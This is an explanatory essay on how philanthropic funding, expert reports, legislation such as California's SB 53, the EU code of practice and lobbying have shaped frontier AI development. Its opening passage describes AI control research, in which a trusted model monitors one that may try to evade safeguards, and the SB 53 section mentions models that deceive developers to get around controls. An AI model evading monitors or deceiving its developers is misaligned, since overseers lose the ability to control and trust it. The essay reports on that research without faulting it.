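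Smaller grants may have achieved more. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, received more than $20 million, a fraction of the cost of one training run. In 2023 it published work on "AI control", the study of how a developer could safely use a model that may be trying to get round its safeguards. One method is to have a weaker, more trusted model check what the stronger one does. Google DeepMind has since made such monitoring part of its published safety approach, and the UK's AI Security Institute set up a team to study it. Companies would have monitored their agents anyway, if only to catch mistakes and misuse, but Redwood influenced the direction of frontier AI by giving them a way to test whether the monitoring would withstand a model trying to evade it.

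University centres have had slower effects. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Frontier companies haven't rebuilt their models around that idea, but they have hired the centre's graduates, including Rohin Shah, who went on to lead safety research at Google DeepMind. The grant helped train these researchers, but their employers now set much of their agenda.

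Other grants are meant to influence AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start CSET, and it has paid for fellowships that place technical experts in Congress and federal agencies. These grants can affect the conditions of AI development only if officials act on the resulting advice.

### When one funder dominates

Critics say that so large a funder narrows the field, because researchers learn which questions it likes. Some would rather see the money go to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. A simple example shows how much the number of funders can matter. Suppose any one funder has a one-in-five chance of backing an unusual proposal. If there is only one funder, the proposal fails 80% of the time. If ten funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is

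1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The neural-network researchers of 2004 needed only one sympathetic listener, and they found him at CIFAR.

Coefficient Giving's defenders can reply that without it there would have been fewer funders, and that for years hardly anyone else would pay for this work. In 2025 it also offered $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas, including some that might show its assumptions to be wrong. Ten funders who consult the same experts are not really independent, so adding more would help less than the example suggests.

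The reply justifies the grants, but safety research still depends on Coefficient Giving. The funder also supports Epoch AI and CSET, whose estimates are the source of much of what outsiders know about training compute. There is no sign that the funding has biased those estimates. But if Coefficient Giving lost interest, there would be less safety research and less evidence about the companies. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which gives outsiders another reason to want public money in the field.

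### Following researchers or setting a target

Public funders can back what researchers want to do, as CIFAR did, or tell them what to achieve. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told them what to achieve when it offered a prize for a driverless car that could cross the Mojave Desert. No car finished in 2004, but five did in 2005. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team, later started Google's self-driving car project.

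DARPA could set that target because everyone would know whether a car had finished. In 2004 nobody could have written a similar target for neural networks, since most experts expected them to fail. Targets therefore suit problems with a clear test, while open grants suit ideas whose value is still in doubt. Funding a target that companies already pursue is likely to achieve the least, because they would probably have reached it anyway.

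American funding is moving towards targets and large projects. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but it made about 20% fewer new grants and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. In March 2026 the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, offered $293 million and gave applicants about six weeks before the first deadline. That is enough time for groups that already have partners and administrators, but probably not for a professor with an unconventional idea and a full teaching load.

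Access to computing can have the same effect. NAIRR's reviewers consider whether a proposal fits the programme's focus areas and promises near-term progress. One focus area covers interpretability, security and trust, so the rules favour some research that companies may neglect, but they also disadvantage speculative projects, few of which can promise quick results.

### Whether public alignment research has changed the companies

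Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Governments only recently began funding it on a noticeable scale. In 2023, NSF opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set aside £59 million to develop AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In 2025, the AI Security Institute started a fund called the Alignment Project. By February 2026, the fund had grown to about £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects.

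There is no public evidence that any of these programmes has changed how a frontier company trains or releases its models. Most are too new to judge, and a company could adopt a result without saying so. But the main methods for shaping a model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human preferences, reached products through the companies' own researchers. DPO is a partial exception, but companies wanted it because it was simpler, whether or not it made models safer.

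The companies also help pay for the research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic is a partner. Their involvement could make them more willing to use the results, but it could also steer researchers towards problems the companies want solved. The published grants don't show which has happened.

Public money spent on testing has a clearer record. In 2025 American government testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. British testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. Both groups found specific faults that OpenAI could repair without delaying its next model.

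## Whether scientific advice changes law and company conduct

OpenAI could fix the faults that government testers found without giving anything up. Experts who want a new law or slower development are asking for much more, and other people usually support or oppose the same measures. Judging the experts' influence requires knowing what they proposed, what changed, who else wanted the change, and which parts of the proposal were dropped.

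Five cases are well enough known to trace, but they overlap. Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, reviewed a draft of California's expert report, helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, and chairs the International AI Safety Report. The cases therefore partly reflect the influence of one very famous professor.

### The letter that asked for a pause

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did.

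No frontier company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. That April, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Google was working on Gemini, and Musk launched his own frontier company, xAI, within months. Under the race model, a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and the letter could not compel them all to pause.

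The letter's lesser requests had more success. They included a call for governments to track the most capable models and large concentrations of computing power. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and their largest computing clusters. A group of European legislators working on the AI Act responded directly to the letter, promising rules for the most capable models and calling for an international summit. Britain held one in November 2023.

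The letter probably made officials act sooner than they otherwise would have, but the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and ChatGPT's success would have drawn ministers' attention to AI anyway. The officials' actions did not slow anyone down, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office.

### California's second attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Academics were divided, with Hinton and Bengio supporting the bill and Fei-Fei Li arguing that it would hurt universities and open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

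Newsom then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a report on what California should do instead. Li had criticized the vetoed bill, and Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her new start-up, World Labs. But Bengio and Helen Toner, who supported stricter rules, reviewed the draft, and the California governor's office (2025) announced that the final version incorporated public comments.

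In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that companies should disclose more and that outsiders should be able to check what they disclose, an approach the report called "trust but verify". They took no position on any bill. Much of their evidence came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which some of them compile. For example, they cited companies' average score of 15% in the 2024 Index for disclosing how people use their models.

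Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first dealt only with whistleblowers and public computing. After the report came out, he added disclosure requirements. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing the earlier one. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the final text, so readers can compare it with the experts' proposals and the vetoed bill.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Expert report (2025) | SB 53 (law, 2025) |
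|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Write one and follow it | Publish risks and precautions | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban proposed in its key principles | No ban |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Independent assessment is "essential" | Disclose any use of outside assessors |
| Outside researchers | No protection | Legal protection for good-faith testing | No protection |
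| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Consider contractors, and dangers that break no law | New cover only for staff who manage serious risks, but including dangers that break no law |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | A government system open to companies and users | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; the public may report too |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Not among its key principles | No requirement |
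| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | None proposed in its key principles | $1 million per violation |

The experts clearly influenced the wording of SB 53. Its opening findings praise the group's "sound principles" and repeat several of them almost word for word, but with some omissions. The report called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing "key instruments" of transparency. The statute's version of that sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. Another finding repeats the report's claim that transparency helps accountability, competition and public trust, but omits the phrase "trust but verify".

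SB 53's operative clauses cover three of the five areas in which the report said companies should disclose more: safety practices, security and testing before release. They leave out where training data comes from, which an earlier California law partly covers, and how people use the models. They also require something outside the five areas, that companies send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, shows why this requirement was worth adding.

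The law might not have required OpenAI to report the attack itself, however. Stolen weights or loss of control count as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and lawyers could dispute whether it applies. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested a much broader test that included material harm to property or financial interests. An attack on another company would probably have met that test.

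Penalties shrank even more from SB 1047 to SB 53. Gemini Ultra's training compute cost almost $200 million. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost the developer of such a model up to $20 million the first time and up to $60 million after that. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so for them the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

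Under California's SB 53, a company can also weaken its own safety plan without anyone's permission, though it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it gave the state no power to object.

### Who decided what came back

Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch". A version of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 still required audits, starting in 2030, but the version that passed did not. The California Legislature's analysis dates the last major amendments to 5 September, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. Companies had obvious reasons to want the audit requirement removed, but that doesn't prove they were responsible for its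 removal.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain how SB 53 differs from it. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold, covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (University models use far less. Switzerland's Apertus used about a sixteenth of that amount.) The bills differ in how much they could cost a developer, which is what most of the companies had complained about.

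Others besides the experts wanted SB 53, including the three advocacy groups that sponsored it: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Wiener had already got a tougher bill through the legislature. The major developers lost little when safety plans became compulsory because, according to the statute, they were already publishing them voluntarily.

Without the report, Wiener would probably have tried again, and Newsom might have vetoed that bill too. The report gave Newsom a reason to sign that didn't require him to admit the veto had been a mistake. It also helped determine that SB 53 would keep SB 1047's duty to disclose but not its audits or its ban on releasing dangerous models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom's hope that the law would be a blueprint for other states. If it is, those states may also adopt the experts' wording.

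### Europe's code of practice

The EU gave outside experts more direct control over the wording of a code of practice. Its AI Act describes the duties of developers of general-purpose models only briefly and leaves the detail to this code. This arrangement was partly a victory for companies. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted to protect start-ups such as Mistral and had argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

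In September 2024 the European Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, including Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, who later became a lead writer of the California report. About 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it promise to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also promise to use independent evaluators, a requirement California had dropped. But a company doesn't need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and can't find anyone qualified.

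Early drafts also required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers had privileged access to the drafting, including meetings with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. Company influence may not have been the only reason for the change, since some experts thought discrimination belonged under other parts of the Act.

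OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU AI Act and show in some other way that they do, so the wording drafted by the code's chairs has force even over companies that rejected it. The European Commission can now fine developers that break the Act's rules.

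Much of the safety chapter resembles what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already promised in their own policies. In those parts, the experts contributed by putting the promises in a form that a company can't quietly abandon. If the Commission had written the code, it would probably have consulted many of the same people, but with few technical staff it would have depended more on the companies. Of the five cases, this one gives the clearest evidence that academics changed the conditions of frontier development, because they wrote the text that the Commission approved.

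### A report that may not recommend anything

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 British summit, where governments asked Bengio to lead a survey of the science. Its mandate rules out policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can nominate experts to the same panel. This also makes the report's influence hard to trace, because it contains no proposals to compare with later laws.

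The International AI Safety Report supplies definitions that others use. The California report, for example, borrows its definition of AGI, and a legislator who wants to know whether a danger is real can cite it without relying on a company or a campaign group. This is useful to officials who already want to act, but the report had little effect on those who didn't. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 to inform a summit in Paris the following month. At the summit, Vice-President JD Vance told the other governments that the AI future wouldn't "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

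Nobody has identified a clause in any statute that exists because of the Safety Report. The report may stop people from using arguments over basic facts to delay a decision, but that effect would leave almost no trace in a legal text.

### From Georgetown to the chip controls

The experts behind the American chip controls gained their influence by becoming officials. Transformer, relying on WIRED's reporting, attributes the key work to a few people who had worked at both CSET and the White House science office. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had also served on the National Security Commission on AI. He, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan all joined the Biden administration, which introduced the controls in October 2022.

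The proposal had been public since at least 2020, when Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* through Brookings. They wanted the United States and its allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so that China would have to keep buying advanced chips abroad and democracies could then refuse particular buyers. In 2021 the National Security Commission, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, also recommended tighter controls on equipment.

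The government went further, restricting sales to all of China of the most advanced chips as well as the equipment used to make them. Khan and Flynn's title shows the tension between the two measures. Restricting equipment keeps China dependent on foreign chips, but refusing to sell it those chips gives it a reason to make its own, as its later refusal of H200s suggests.

Other people wanted controls too. Trump's first administration had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands to stop a sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The security agencies would probably have asked for more no matter who worked at the White House. CSET probably helped by showing which machines and chips mattered most, and may have brought the rules forward by a year or two.

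Chip companies opposed the controls and lost, at least at first. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just within the limits, and DeepSeek trained V3 on one of them, the H800. Lobbying achieved more after 2025, when a new president was willing to allow some sales.

The case is a strong example of expert influence but a weaker one of academic influence, because Matheny and his colleagues had to leave the university to use their research, much as AlexNet's creators had to join Google. Chhabra has since gone to Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on sales to China, so a policy centre that trains officials may also train a company's advocates.

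### What companies spend

Ordinary lobbying is cheap by the industry's standards. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Meta spent about $24 million. These figures cover lobbying on all subjects but exclude lobbying of state governments, which have passed the main American laws on frontier AI.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise money to help or oppose candidates), had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, a rival group that supports more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's $40 million is more than the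 National Science Foundation will spend over five years on the centre that runs NAIRR.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results of the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent over $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won without it, so judging a group's influence by whether it got what it wanted can overstate that influence.

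Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but he lost. Leading the Future may also have achieved its aim elsewhere, because state legislators considering mandatory audits now know they could face similar opposition at the next election.

In the general election, by contrast, Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, to the House of Representatives. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, found that both networks had mostly stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election,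 when the industry had become unpopular. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Leading the Future's strategist, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News that the group wants a national framework (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). The group opposes what it calls a patchwork of state rules. A federal law that overrode state laws could be stricter or much weaker than California's SB 53, but either way it could undo several years of expert work in the state at once. SB 53 gives way to federal law under its own terms.

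### Bills that companies support

Companies also influence laws by supporting them. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that would examine a developer's models and vouch for their safety. As first proposed, it would also have given developers that passed this examination a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conduct and conflicts of interest.

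Both bills address a real problem, since an audit is of little use if anyone can call themselves an auditor. They also take up an idea that the expert report argued for and SB 53 left out. But California's scheme doesn't require developers to use a verification body, so the companies supported a form of outside checking that they could decline.

Their support may still help people who want stricter requirements. Once a state has approved verifiers, a later law can require companies to use them, and legislators can't object that no qualified verifiers exist. Illinois has already required audits from 2028, and the White House Accord includes a promise of earlier ones. Audits had been dropped from SB 53, and it took another state and a series of security failures to bring them back.

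### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper asking what would happen if AI took over AI research. They included Hinton, Bengio, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, Dawn Song of both Berkeley and Meta, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a programme at Cambridge.

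GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the paper's central argument about an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, but AI systems that could do the same work could run as many copies, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. According to the paper, the feedback from AI building better AI might outweigh the tendency of research to become harder over time.

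The researchers don't claim that AI will begin improving itself. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists their caveats: computing power could run short, some tasks could be hard to automate, better models could bring diminishing returns, and training runs could take too long.

The authors want three things from governments:

- **Visibility.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how they divide their research spending and whether AI makes important research decisions. Auditors would work inside the companies.
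- **Ways to slow down.** Governments would set safety requirements for continuing development, could limit how fast capabilities grow, and would be able to stop dangerous experiments.
- **Preparation.** They would plan for emergencies such as AI-driven cyberattacks, mass unemployment and loss of control over AI.

Joint authorship gave the academics evidence they couldn't have gathered themselves. The paper's most striking number comes from Anthropic, which reported that AI did 26% of its research with only light supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier. Joint authorship also made it harder to dismiss the warning that AI research may soon run itself, because a minister can object that a professor has never seen the inside of a frontier company but can't say the same of OpenAI's chief scientist.

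The companies also benefited. Anthropic was weeks away from listing on the stock market, and the warning that its product may soon do the work of millions of top researchers also appeals to investors. The claim sounds less like advertising when it comes from Hinton, Bengio and Cambridge.

The paper may also give a misleading impression of what academics think. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. A CSET workshop report found no consensus among experts on whether progress would speed up or level off, and warned that new data might not settle the matter because each side would interpret it differently. HotNews.ro notes in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște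 o „explozie” periculoasă* that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, wasn't among the authors. Academics who doubt the premise had no reason to sign, so the author list can't show how many academics agree with the companies' scientists.

The academics mostly relied on the companies' standing and data for the facts, but they may have gained some influence over remedies. Amodei had made broadly similar proposals two weeks earlier, but the paper goes into much more detail about what companies should reveal, and it proposes powers to stop experiments that a company might badly want to run. It is unusual for a frontier company's chief scientist to put his name to that, even in a personal capacity. Pachocki's proposal in November for agreed limits on capabilities suggests that he meant it.

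In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Company leaders could sign it easily because it required nothing of them. If company leaders alone had been able to decide what joint statements said, the 2026 paper would presumably have been as vague.

The paper has not yet changed any law. The White House Accord followed a day later, too soon for the paper to have influenced it. Field and colleagues found that almost all of their interviewees, both academics and company researchers, favoured measures to increase transparency, so joint authorship was probably least necessary for the paper's call for visibility.

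### When advice has worked

Advice has worked best when a government had already decided to act and needed to know how. The European Commission appointed chairs for its code of practice because the AI Act required a code. Newsom asked for a report after his veto left him without a policy. The Biden administration hired people from CSET because it already saw China's technology as a threat. By contrast, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed a policy that no government had asked for.

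Divisions within the industry help, but they matter less. Anthropic's endorsement made it harder for other developers to claim that SB 53 was unworkable, and Meta's refusal to sign didn't defeat the European code once Meta's rivals had signed. But SB 1047 failed even though Anthropic had come round to it, and the chip controls passed despite opposition from the chip companies. In both cases, an executive who had made up his mind made the decision. Agreement among experts may also matter, since Newsom could cite respected academics who opposed SB 1047 but far fewer who opposed SB 53.

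Successful expert advice has changed the conditions of AI development several times, but not its pace at the leading companies. SB 53 and the European code require companies to disclose, test and report, while the chip controls slow foreign companies. None of the five cases led a government to slow an American frontier company.

Five cases can't establish a rule, especially when the same people appear in several of them, and famous cases leave out advice that officials quietly took or ignored. But the September paper offers a fair test, because it recommends both making companies report how much of their research AI does and limiting how fast they may go. If the pattern holds, Congress will find the reporting requirement much easier to pass. Wiener, who takes his seat in Congress in January, has already lost a bill that could have stopped a release and passed one without that power.
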